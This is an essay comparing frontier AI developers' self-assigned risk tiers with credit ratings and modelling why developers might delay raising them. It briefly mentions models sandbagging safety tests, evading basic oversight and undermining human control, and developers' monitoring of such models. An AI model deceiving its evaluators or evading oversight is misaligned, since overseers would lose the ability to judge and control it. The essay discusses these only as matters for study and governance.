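# Self-Assigned Risk Tiers for Frontier AI Models and the Incentives to Delay Raising Them

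## How AI developers grade their own models, and how credit ratings work

A risk tier is a level in an AI developer's safety policy. The developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and assigns it a tier based on the results. Each tier requires safeguards, and those for the higher tiers are expensive. The developer, which hopes to sell the model, itself decides when the model is dangerous enough to move to a higher tier.

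A company that assigns its own models' risk tiers has a reason to raise them late. It is hard to tell from AI developers' record whether they do this, because the first policy of this kind dates only from September 2023. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, face a similar decision whenever a borrower weakens, and have done so for decades. They often downgrade late, and economists have worked out part of the reason. How much of this applies to AI depends on how similar risk tiers are to credit ratings.

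### From a written threshold to a decision

Safety policies of this sort are now common among large developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published policies, lists twelve companies with provisions on accountability, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eight of the twelve also set conditions for halting development. The most detailed evidence on tier decisions comes from three of the twelve: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind.

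All three follow roughly the same steps. The company writes down a capability threshold, meaning an ability that puts a model in a higher tier. Staff test the model, and someone senior then makes a determination, the formal decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the safeguards for the new tier become required.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. It contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, a third concerns AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research. For now, Anthropic tests the fourth threshold only on AI research.

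A model can cross this last threshold in either of two ways. It could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress looks likely to accelerate further.

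Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. Because progress compounds, this more than doubles the yearly gain. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. The effective gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one give 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 2 × 9 = 18. AI could also double each researcher's output without doubling the rate of progress, because progress need not rise in proportion to research input.

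Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, fund ambitious security research, and systematically test its models for dangerous tendencies. It must also get outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, the public assessment of its models' risks that it issues every three to six months. The policy also recommends measures for the whole industry, including security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

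Anthropic's own experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy, approve the report and make the final determination. They then pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the risk anyway.

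OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a High model removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks today. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A Critical model can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

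OpenAI's requirements are much stricter at Critical than at High. It must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what adequate Critical safeguards would be. A halt is about the largest consequence a developer could attach to its own finding. When a consequence this large depends on crossing a single boundary, it is called a cliff effect.

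OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper study by experts. But the chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members and chair, makes all final decisions, and may decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

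That text dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with new laws and described the earlier text as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the text.

Google calls its version of these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) places a model at the cyber level if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still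 far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold.

Google is less clear about who approves a release. An "appropriate governance function" must first find the remaining risk acceptable, but Google does not name an officer or a committee. Its one-paragraph description of governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a procedure for escalation.

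A model's tier also depends on whose policy applies. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. All three companies have one for automated research, and Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's lower research threshold requires progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but a company progressing at three times the old pace would probably exceed Anthropic's threshold but not meet this OpenAI test. Whether it reached Google's threshold would depend on the meaning of "substantially".

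None of the companies lets test scores alone decide a model's tier. OpenAI combines its scores with "holistic judgment", and Google acknowledges that its assessments involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic states that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it concedes that the research threshold in particular "has proven difficult to operationalize". Testing methods are so new that it is hard to see what else the companies could do. But judgement leaves room for stickiness, the tendency of a grade to stay the same after the evidence has changed. Some stickiness is innocent, because tests take time and a careful assessor may want to confirm a result with a second test. The suspect kind is conflict-driven delay, which arises because the assessor loses something by announcing bad news.

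### The tier, the safeguards and the risk that remains

The policies distinguish between a model's capability tier, its safeguards and its overall risk level, which public discussion often confuses. The capability tier describes what the model could do without safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the danger, such as filters that block dangerous answers or security that keeps thieves from copying the model. The overall risk level is the developer's judgement of how much danger remains with the safeguards working, usually expressed in words such as "very low" or "low".

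A model that can guide a person with basic scientific training through making a known pathogen belongs in a higher tier, however good its filters are. If the filters hold, the developer may report that the overall risk is still low without contradicting itself. Readers can therefore infer little about whether the tier has changed from a statement that risk "remains low."

The developers' documents reflect this separation. OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report and a separate Safeguards Report. Google first assesses "inherent" risk, without mitigations, and then "residual" risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) first argues, in its chapter on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend), that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. The chapter then considers how likely misalignment is and whether Anthropic's defences would limit the harm, and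 gives the overall risk assessment under a separate heading.

Anthropic's use of the term "AI Safety Level", or ASL, has added to the confusion. Its policy once applied the term to both models and the protections around them. Since October 2024 the term has covered only the protections, and Anthropic now uses it only for those already in place. "ASL-3" therefore describes safeguards, though people still commonly speak of an "ASL-3 model".

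The companies also consider competitors at different stages. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own safeguards if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, it publicly admits the change, and its protections stay stronger than the rival's. Google may count the same situation as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk. The weapons thresholds are harder to shift this way because they use fixed baselines that a rival's release does not change. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic measures novel-weapons ability against a world with only the best AI of 2023, and Google uses a baseline without generative AI.

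A developer reluctant to give bad news can therefore leave the tier unchanged, or raise it on time but judge its own safeguards generously, so that the overall risk level stays the same. The tier is easier to study because it has a written definition and formal obligations attached.

### Ruling a danger out, and failing to

A developer that keeps a model in a lower tier normally relies on a rule-out, an evidence-based finding that the model lacks the dangerous ability. This is easy when models are weak. If a model fails at the simple parts of planning a cyberattack, nobody needs to test the hard parts.

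As models improve, it gets harder to rule out that they have a dangerous capability. Tests only approximate the dangerous task, and a model may pass all of them without anyone knowing whether it could do the task itself. Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model lacks the capability, because users may later find better prompts or give the model better tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also watches for "sandbagging", where a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in ordinary use.

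When a developer can neither rule out that a model has crossed a threshold nor establish that it has, it can make a precautionary designation and treat the model as though it had crossed. The developer doesn't wait for evidence of danger, and the model stays in the higher tier until someone produces evidence of safety. Google builds this standard into its lower-level threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when it is good enough at understanding its circumstances and evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

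OpenAI's model Astra went through both stages within a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI added safeguards before it had a firmer finding. On 18 August, it reported that it had begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for certain training runs and evaluations. It estimated that its monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported more evidence and firmly concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

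The precautionary step can either speed up or delay the disclosure of bad news. It lets a developer act on partial evidence without conceding that its product is dangerous, which ought to make early action easier. But "we cannot rule it out" is a milder announcement than "it can do this", and a company could stay with the milder one for a long time.

### Credit ratings in brief

A credit rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. Companies, governments and individual bonds all have ratings. S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. S&P and Fitch rate the safest borrowers AAA, then go down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and CCC to D, for a borrower already in default. Plus and minus signs subdivide most of these grades, so the full scale has about twenty steps. Moody's uses a similar scale with different labels, such as Aaa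 and Baa.

The step from BBB− to BB+ matters more than the others. Borrowers rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and those below are "speculative grade", or junk. Many pension funds and insurers have rules that limit or forbid holding junk bonds. When an agency downgrades a company from BBB− to BB+, some investors may therefore have to sell its bonds whatever they think of the company, and its cost of borrowing can jump. In credit, this outsized response to a one-step downgrade is called a cliff effect.

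Borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate them. Until around 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The large agencies then began to charge the companies that issue the bonds, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. This could lead an agency to go easy on a client. The need to protect its reputation discourages this, since a rating is worth buying only as long as investors believe it.

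Rating agencies can signal a possible downgrade by attaching a negative "outlook" to a rating, or by putting a borrower on a watch list while a committee of analysts considers the change. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra did something similar, but OpenAI also imposed new safeguards immediately, whereas a watch listing leaves the rating unchanged.

Researchers study these movements as rating migration. They take all the borrowers with a given rating at the start of a year and count where they stand at the end. The chance of moving from grade *i* to grade *j* is then

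*p(i → j)* = (borrowers at *i* in January and at *j* in December) ÷ (all borrowers at *i* in January).

A migration matrix shows what percentage of borrowers at each credit rating keep that rating or move to another over a year, with one row for each starting rating. For example, if 200 borrowers start the year at BBB and 8 of them end it at BB, the entry for that move is 4%. In real matrices, most borrowers end the year with the rating they started with. That alone does not prove that rating changes are delayed, because most borrowers' finances do not change much in a year. Showing delay requires a second measure of borrowers' financial health that changes sooner than the rating does.

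### Where the comparison holds

The highest credit rating, AAA, is the best one, whereas the highest AI tier is for the most dangerous models. A tier increase, the decision to place a model in a more dangerous tier, therefore corresponds to a credit downgrade. For example, OpenAI's decision to move Astra to Critical is equivalent to a rating agency downgrading a borrower to junk.

Credit ratings resemble capability tiers less closely in what they measure. A credit rating takes account of the borrower's defences, such as cash reserves, and a bond's rating may also reflect collateral. This makes it more like an AI developer's overall risk level than its capability tier, which deliberately excludes safeguards. Ratings and tiers are comparable in how they function, because somebody must decide to change the grade, and crossing a boundary brings new burdens.

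Two differences between credit ratings and AI risk tiers limit what anyone can learn from the AI record. First, borrowers recover as well as decline, so a researcher can test whether an agency is slower to downgrade than to upgrade. Successive AI models mostly become more capable. A developer might withdraw a precautionary designation after better tests, but this doesn't happen regularly enough to allow the same comparison. The second and more serious difference is that some borrowers eventually default, and an investigator can then check how each agency rated them a year earlier. AI models have no comparable outcome. A catastrophe would prove a tier too low, but safeguards exist to prevent one. If none occurs, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried to misuse it. Later tests can show that a model was more capable than its developer had thought,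 but their results are much easier to dispute than a missed payment.

| Feature | Credit ratings | AI risk tiers | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | Downgrade | Tier increase | Yes |
| Cost at a boundary | Forced bond sales, dearer borrowing | New safeguards, sometimes a halt to development | Yes |
| Basis of the decision | Committee judgement on finances and prospects | Internal judgement on tests and expert opinion | Largely |
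| Who decides | An agency, usually paid by the borrower | The developer itself | Strained; banks that model their own risks are closer |
| Number of grades | About twenty | One to three for each kind of danger | Strained; small changes in the evidence do not show |
| Direction of travel | Up and down | Capability mostly rises | Strained |
| Later check on accuracy | Default | No equivalent event | Breaks down |

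## Theory: why a rater may hold back bad news

A rater may delay bad news because it fears having to retract it, in which case it delays good news too. It may also delay bad news because announcing it loses the rater money, in which case it has no reason to delay good news. Outsiders cannot tell at first which reason explains a delay. Economists have modelled both causes for credit ratings, and much of their reasoning applies to AI risk tiers, though some important parts do not.

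### Fear of having to reverse

Moody's stated policy is to change a rating only when it is unlikely to have to reverse the change soon. In *Avoiding the rating bounce*, Löffler (2002) worked out how much delay this policy would cause by itself. The agency in the model observes each borrower's credit quality exactly and gains nothing by rating a borrower too highly. Credit quality is a number that moves up or down at random from month to month, and each of the agency's 17 grades covers a range of that number.

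An agency that announced every move across a grade boundary would often have to reverse itself. Small movements are more common than large ones, so a borrower that has just slipped into a lower grade is usually only a little way into it and may well drift back. A borrower exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of being back in the old grade a year later, and only an 18% chance of having fallen below the new one.

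It can avoid this by waiting until the borrower is well past the boundary. Suppose the agency will accept a probability *q* that the borrower drifts back within *m* years. It must then wait until the borrower has passed the boundary by a distance of

*d* = −Φ⁻¹(*q*) × √*m*

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and one unit of distance is the standard deviation of a year's change in credit quality. If the agency accepts a 20% chance of reversal within one year, *d* comes to 0.84. A grade is only 0.91 units wide, so the agency lets the borrower sink through almost a whole extra grade before it acts.

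Löffler simulated 10,000 ten-year histories under each of several rating policies. If the agency changes a rating only when the chance of reversing it within six months is at most 20%, 55% of ratings last a year unchanged, compared with 35% if it announces every crossing of a rating boundary. For a borrower that starts with a 0.94% chance of defaulting within a year, that chance has typically risen by the month before its first downgrade to 1.04% if the agency announces every crossing, 1.30% under the 20% policy, and 2.41% under the most cautious policy simulated. If the agency checked borrowers only twice a year but reported every crossing it found, the figure would be 1.16%, lower than under either cautious policy.

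Caution also makes rating changes come in runs. Under the 20% policy, two successive changes go in the same direction 1.7 times as often as in opposite directions, compared with 0.4 times for the agency that announces everything. The cautious agency changes a rating only when the borrower is already close to the next boundary, so the next change tends to go the same way. These runs occur even though Löffler's agency has no clients to protect, whereas critics have taken runs in real ratings as a sign that agencies release bad news gradually to spare their clients.

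Real agencies have reasons to dislike reversals this much. Investors who trade on rating changes pay for each trade, and Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher (2013), in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, report that users of ratings consistently prefer stable ones. Agencies generally meet this preference by discounting the ups and downs of the business cycle. Kiff and colleagues found that these ratings are steadier at first, but predict defaults less well and are prone to sudden large drops. Shareholders also seem to dislike reversals. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, found that Moody's share price reacted badly when the agency reversed a rating, but not consistently when a highly rated borrower defaulted.

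Even paying a rater for accuracy can make it slow to acknowledge mistakes. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, model an agency that rates a project in two successive periods, with effort that nobody else can observe. To get the most careful first rating, the client should pay only if the two ratings agree and the project performs as rated. But then an agency that got the first rating wrong can earn nothing from the second, so it stops putting in effort. The best compromise still pays too little after a mistake, which delays the agency in acknowledging it. A safety team whose standing depends on its past determinations holding up could have a similar problem.

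AI developers have some reason to fear reversals. If one noisy test puts a model over a threshold and a better test puts it back under, the company has built expensive safeguards for nothing, and its staff may take the next alarm less seriously. The fear should be weaker than in credit, though, because capability mostly rises from one model to the next. Löffler's borrower has an even chance of drifting back because its quality has no trend. With a trend of one standard deviation a year away from the old grade, the chance of being back across the boundary after a year would fall to 16%. A rater willing to accept a 20% chance of reversal would then not need to wait. The size of that trend is a guess, but if a developer expects its next model to be stronger, the risk of a false alarm is not a very strong reason to delay.

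### Conflict of interest, in numbers

A rater with a conflict of interest would delay even if its tests had no noise in them. Suppose a developer has a model that may have crossed a capability threshold. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the model has crossed, a tier increase brings in safeguards that avoid harm worth 1,000. The safeguards cost 20 whether or not the model has crossed. Writing *p* for the probability that it has, society gains on average from a tier increase when

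1,000 × *p* > 20

which means when *p* is above 2%. Society should want the increase while the model is still very probably below the threshold.

The developer's sums come out differently. Most of the harm would fall on other people, so say the developer bears a tenth of it, or 100. It pays the 20 for safeguards. It also loses 30 in revenue, because the higher tier holds up the launch and puts off some customers. It gains from a tier increase only when

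100 × *p* > 20 + 30

and so it waits until *p* reaches 50%. (Society leaves out the 30 on the assumption that customers spend the money elsewhere and are about as well off. If they lost the full 30 in real value, society's threshold would rise, but only to 5%.)

Log-odds turn the gap between 2% and 50% into a length of time. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 1 to 49, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

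*L*(*p*) = ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]

Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up. By Bayes's rule, a test result multiplies the odds that a model is over the threshold by how many times as likely that result is from a model over the threshold as from one under it. Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the log-odds. For example, a result that is 1.65 times as likely from a model over the threshold as from one under it adds ln 1.65, or about 0.5.

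If each month brings evidence worth 0.5, the delay is

[*L*(50%) − *L*(2%)] ÷ 0.5 = [0 − (−3.89)] ÷ 0.5 ≈ 7.8 months.

The probability passes 5% after two months, 13% after four and 29% after six. A company that publishes risk assessments every three to six months, as Anthropic does, would issue at least one in that time. It could truthfully write in that assessment that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, and so could be nearly eight months late without lying.

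The developer delays more because other people bear part of the harm than because it would lose revenue. With no revenue at stake, it would still wait until 20%, about five months. If it bore all the harm itself but still lost the revenue, it would act at 5%, after about two months. A company that gives less weight to strangers' losses than to its own costs will therefore be late even if it has no revenue to protect.

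An honest assessor that dislikes reversals behaves quite differently from the conflicted developer on the same numbers. Suppose it counts all of the harm, but any change of tier, up or down, carries a penalty of 10 for disruption and embarrassment. It raises the tier when 1,000 × *p* − 20 is more than 10, which means *p* is above 3%. It lowers the tier again when 20 − 1,000 × *p* is more than 10, which means *p* is below 1%. If evidence arrives at the same pace, it raises the tier about 0.8 months late and lowers it about 1.4 months late. The conflicted developer, once it had raised the tier, would be willing to lower it as soon as *p* fell below 50%, which is far too early.

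The example is crude because it treats the choice as now or never, whereas a developer might reasonably wait a few weeks for a better test. It also assumes that the developer estimates *p* honestly. People who want a low number may give each new result too little weight. If they credit the evidence with only 0.25 a month, the delay doubles to almost 16 months, and nothing in their records will suggest bad faith.

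### Reputation as a restraint

The usual answer to these concerns is that a rater wants to protect its reputation. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, asked when that is enough to keep ratings honest. In their model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *b*. The agency gets a private signal of the investment's quality, which is right with probability *e*. The issuer sees the proposed rating and then decides whether to pay a fee *F* to have it published. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns the fee only by giving a good one. Some investors understand these incentives and others take ratings at face value. If the investment defaults, investors find out whether the agency had seen a bad signal, and an agency that hid one loses its future profits, worth *R*.

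After a bad signal, the investment is truly bad with probability *e* and then defaults with probability *b*. The agency therefore gives a false good rating when

*F* > *e* × *b* × *R*

that is, when the fee is larger than the expected damage to its reputation. To put invented numbers on it, if the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time and the agency's reputation is worth 100, any fee above 18 is worth a false rating. If good times cut the default rate to 5%, the figure falls to 4.5. Good times also bring in more investors who trust ratings blindly, and so raise what an issuer will pay for a good one. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2013), in *Ratings quality over the business cycle*, let the value of reputation vary with the economy and likewise found that agencies rate less accurately when fee income is high and defaults are rare.

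Bolton and colleagues model a first rating, not a late downgrade, but it seems fairly safe to apply their result to delay. Agencies collect an annual fee for as long as a bond is outstanding, so an agency that sees a borrower weaken faces much the same choice each year. Bolton and colleagues also found that an agency is more likely to inflate the rating of an issuer that brings it a lot of business. An AI developer that grades its own models is an extreme case, because its only client is itself. Instead of earning a fee, it keeps revenue by leaving the model in the lower tier.

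A developer that keeps a model's risk tier too low seems less likely to be caught than an agency that inflates a credit rating. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors learn the whole truth after a default, though they call this assumption "somewhat extreme." AI models do not default. Unless leaked documents, later tests or outside reviewers provide evidence that the tier is too low, the right-hand side of the condition is close to zero, and even modest revenue would outweigh it.

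A good reputation may also tempt a rater to inflate its ratings. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, model a single agency that is either always truthful or opportunistic, and outsiders can only guess which from its record. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, survey such models and explain that a project with a low rating does not go ahead and so brings no fee, while the fee for a high rating rises with public confidence that the agency is honest. An opportunistic agency therefore has good reason to rate honestly while it builds its reputation, and can profit from that reputation later by inflating ratings. Mathis and colleagues showed that if rating complex products is a major source of the agency's income, it inflates its ratings with certainty once its reputation is good enough. Concern for its reputation keeps it honest only if a large enough part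 of its income comes from other work.

Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their revenue from the models they grade, whereas Google also has a large advertising business to protect. Other things being equal, Google should have the least to gain from understating its models' risk. The argument also means that a developer's past candour is weaker evidence than it seems, because an opportunistic company would also have been candid for a while.

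Jeon and Lovo list four conditions under which reputation can keep a rater truthful. A good rating must not be much more profitable for the rater than a bad one, the rater's private information must be fairly reliable, the rater must not be in too much of a hurry to build a reputation, and its reputation for truthfulness must not already be too strong. For an AI developer, a lower tier is usually much more profitable than a higher one, and capability tests are not very reliable, so at least two conditions look doubtful.

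Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which the rating agency mostly wants to look well informed. If the agency is unsure of its own signal and nearly everyone expects the borrower to survive, it does best to ignore a bad signal and agree with everyone else. This is another reason for delay that doesn't depend on payment. For the same reason, an evaluation team may keep quiet about one alarming result on an AI model that the rest of the company assumes is safe.

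### Cliffs and feedback

Manso (2011), in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, models an agency that has no conflict of interest and wants only to give accurate ratings. The borrower's debt contains a rating trigger, a clause that raises the interest rate when the rating falls, and the borrower's shareholders choose when to default. A low rating raises the interest bill, which makes default more likely and so makes the low rating accurate. A high rating can become accurate in the same way. More than one rating policy may therefore be accurate for the same firm. Manso calls the agency "soft" if it settles on the most lenient of these policies and "tough" if it settles on the harshest. In a numerical example, bankruptcy costs are about 10% of the firm's asset value with the tough agency and almost nothing with the soft one.

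Ratings can fall suddenly under these conditions. A small piece of bad news may make the lenient policy inaccurate, leaving only the harsh one, and the borrower drops several grades at once or defaults immediately. Standard & Poor's faced the circularity in December 2001, just after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose contracts contained several such triggers. "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense," the agency wrote. By 2004 it had accepted that ratings could reflect triggers, though it still had questions about the circularity.

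Manso concludes that agencies should care about a borrower's survival as well as about accuracy. On this view a small fee from the borrower is useful, because it stops if the borrower defaults and so gives the agency a reason to be lenient. This is probably the best defence of having issuers pay for their own ratings, but AI developers cannot use it, because a downgrade makes default more likely, whereas a tier increase brings safeguards and makes harm less likely. There may be odd exceptions, for instance if thieves learn from the announcement which model is worth stealing, but in general a developer that keeps a model in a lower tier is not protecting the public from the effects of the announcement.

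The cliff does carry over to AI. Manso cites a finding by Kraft that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers whose contracts have rating triggers. In a model by Opp and colleagues, which Kashyap and Kovrijnykh summarise, an agency rates more firms highly once regulators attach rules to its ratings. The worked example shows the same effect. If a tier increase costs the developer 60 in revenue instead of 30, it waits until *p* reaches 80%, and the delay grows from 7.8 months to about 10.6. If the loss is 80, the total cost of 100 equals the developer's whole share of the harm, and it won't raise the tier however strong the evidence is. The halt that OpenAI attaches to its Critical level could easily cost that much.

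The height of the cliff also changes over time. While the safeguards are unfinished, a tier increase may delay a launch. Once they work, the company can raise the tier and keep selling. Suppose the developer in the example finishes its safeguards after six months and no longer expects to lose any revenue. Its threshold drops from 50% to 20%. The probability is 29% by then, so the developer raises the tier immediately, although it has learned nothing new about the model that day.

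### Reasons to announce early

A developer's self-interest can also favor announcing a tier increase early, sometimes for reasons that have no counterpart in credit. A dangerous model is usually a capable one, so a higher tier can be good publicity in a way that a credit downgrade is not. A company that declares its model able to break into well-defended systems also tells customers and investors that the model is very good with software. If this publicity were worth 48 in the example, it would reduce the developer's cost from 50 to 2, and the developer would act at 2%, when society wants it to. If it were worth more than 50, the developer would announce a tier increase with no evidence at all.

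Reputation can also encourage a rater to report bad news. Giving some bad grades makes its good grades more credible, and a developer known for caution may find it easier to recruit worried researchers or sell to governments. Some companies also want regulation, either because they fear the technology or because new rules would burden smaller rivals more. A high risk rating helps them make their case to legislators.

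The effect of legal liability is harder to predict. If a model does serious harm, a court is likely to ask what the developer knew and when. Raising the tier promptly, with working safeguards, is good evidence of care. But a written finding that the model was dangerous would also help a claimant, particularly if the safeguards then failed. Liability probably encourages companies that are confident in their safeguards to announce a higher tier early, and it may discourage others from examining their models too closely.

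The strength of these incentives is hard to judge in the abstract. OpenAI placed Astra at Critical despite the consequences, so the incentives evidently have some effect, or other motives are at work.

### What to look for in the evidence

Each of these causes should leave different traces in the record of a rater's decisions.

| Cause | Which changes come late | What lengthens the delay | When the change finally comes |
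|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of reversal | Good and bad news, perhaps unequally | Noisy evidence | After several results agree |
| Conflict of interest | Bad news only | More revenue at stake; more of the harm falling on others | When safeguards are ready and the change has become cheap |
| A reputation worth cashing in | Bad news only | A good name; little income from other work | When exposure looks likely |
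| Wish to look well informed | Any surprising news | Strong agreement among everyone else | After general opinion has moved |
| Cliff effects | Bad news at the boundary that matters | Heavier consequences | Late, and sometimes several grades at once |
| Reasons to announce early | None; some bad news comes too soon | Nothing; publicity and politics shorten it | Near product launches, fundraising or debates over new laws |

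A rater that is slower to downgrade than to upgrade does not necessarily have a conflict of interest. Löffler points out that a mistaken downgrade probably harms a borrower more than a mistaken upgrade, since it can force investors to sell and let lenders tighten their terms. Moody's wrote in 2002 that it tries especially hard to avoid false alarms, because a bad rating can be self-fulfilling. An agency that took these harms seriously might be slower with downgrades even if the borrower paid it nothing. Longer delays at a cliff are also ambiguous, because a false alarm does more harm there. A better test changes who pays the rater while keeping the borrowers and the consequences the same, because fear of false alarms would not explain a change in the delay.

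A tier increase that arrives on the same day as its safeguards may also have an innocent explanation. The developer may have seen the threshold coming and started building early so that the safeguards would be ready when the model crossed it. Since good planning and stalling can produce the same date, the developer's own estimates from the months before would be needed to distinguish them. A developer that was planning well would have thought the model was still safely below the threshold then, while one that was stalling would already have doubted it.

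## Rating statistics: how late credit ratings change

Outsiders can measure how late a rating changes by estimating the borrower's financial health from its accounts and share price, then comparing when the estimate and the rating moved. By this measure, Standard & Poor's downgraded companies about half a year late on average between 1981 and 2001. It upgraded them about three quarters of a year late, a delay that a wish to please paying clients cannot explain.

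### Measuring the delay

These figures come from two economists. Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, matched S&P's ratings of 1,629 borrowers, quarter by quarter, with the companies' accounts and share prices. They gave each company a credit score, *S*, which is a weighted sum of six quantities. Three are working capital, retained earnings and operating profit, each relative to the company's assets. The others are its stock market value relative to its debts, its size, and the number of years it has had a rating. The score implies that

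probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^*S*)

so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of default and a score of 5 means about 0.7%. Altman and Rijken chose the weights that best fitted the record of which companies later defaulted.

The best weights for predicting default depend on how far ahead the prediction is. When Altman and Rijken predicted default within one year, stock market value carried 41% of the total weight and retained earnings, which build up slowly over a company's life, carried almost none. When they predicted default only in the sixth year ahead, market value carried 25% and retained earnings 21%. They then fitted the same six quantities to S&P's actual ratings, and the weights were 20% and 25%. S&P's analysts therefore seem to have judged companies much like an investor worried about default in five years' time but not next year.

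To turn probabilities into grades, Altman and Rijken ranked all the companies by score at the end of each quarter and gave each grade to as many companies as S&P did. If S&P had 300 companies above BBB and 50 at BBB, the companies ranked 301 to 350 received a model rating of BBB. This puts the model and the agency on the same scale, and a recession that hurts every company equally changes no model ratings. Even so, about 40% of the one-year model's ratings changed in a typical quarter, compared with 5.6% of S&P's.

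### Why ratings stay where they are

Agencies say they rate "through the cycle", which means they try to judge a company's long-run health and disregard temporary swings. They are also cautious about changing a rating, even when they think the company's long-run health has changed.

The agencies do not publish a rule for this caution, so Altman and Rijken inferred one. They tried different rules on the model that imitates S&P's ratings until its ratings changed about as often as the real ones and in similar patterns. Under the rule that matched best, the agency does nothing until a company's long-run health is 1.8 notches away from its rating (a notch is one step on the scale, such as BBB+ to BBB). It then closes only part of the gap, 70% for a downgrade and 60% for an upgrade.

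Looking only at the long run cut rating changes by a factor of 1.5, and the cautious policy cut them by a further factor of five. Altman and Rijken (2004), in *How rating agencies achieve rating stability*, had also found that caution mattered more than the long horizon. But Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics*, reported a smaller total reduction, by a factor of 3.5, to which the two contributed equally. Caution therefore explains at least half of the reduction, but its exact share is unsettled. This matters for AI tiers because choosing a long horizon changes what is measured, while caution is a decision about when to act on the measurement.

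### Good news comes later than bad

To measure the delay, Altman and Rijken tracked model ratings for the two years before and after each S&P rating change. They dated the model's change to the point when it had completed half of its largest move, because model ratings usually move gradually. For the one-year model, this point came 0.56 years before the average downgrade and 0.79 years before the average upgrade. The published version, *A Point-in-Time Perspective on Through-the-Cycle Ratings* (2006), rounds these to a half and three quarters of a year.

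By comparing models that differed in only one respect, they could also divide the delay by cause.

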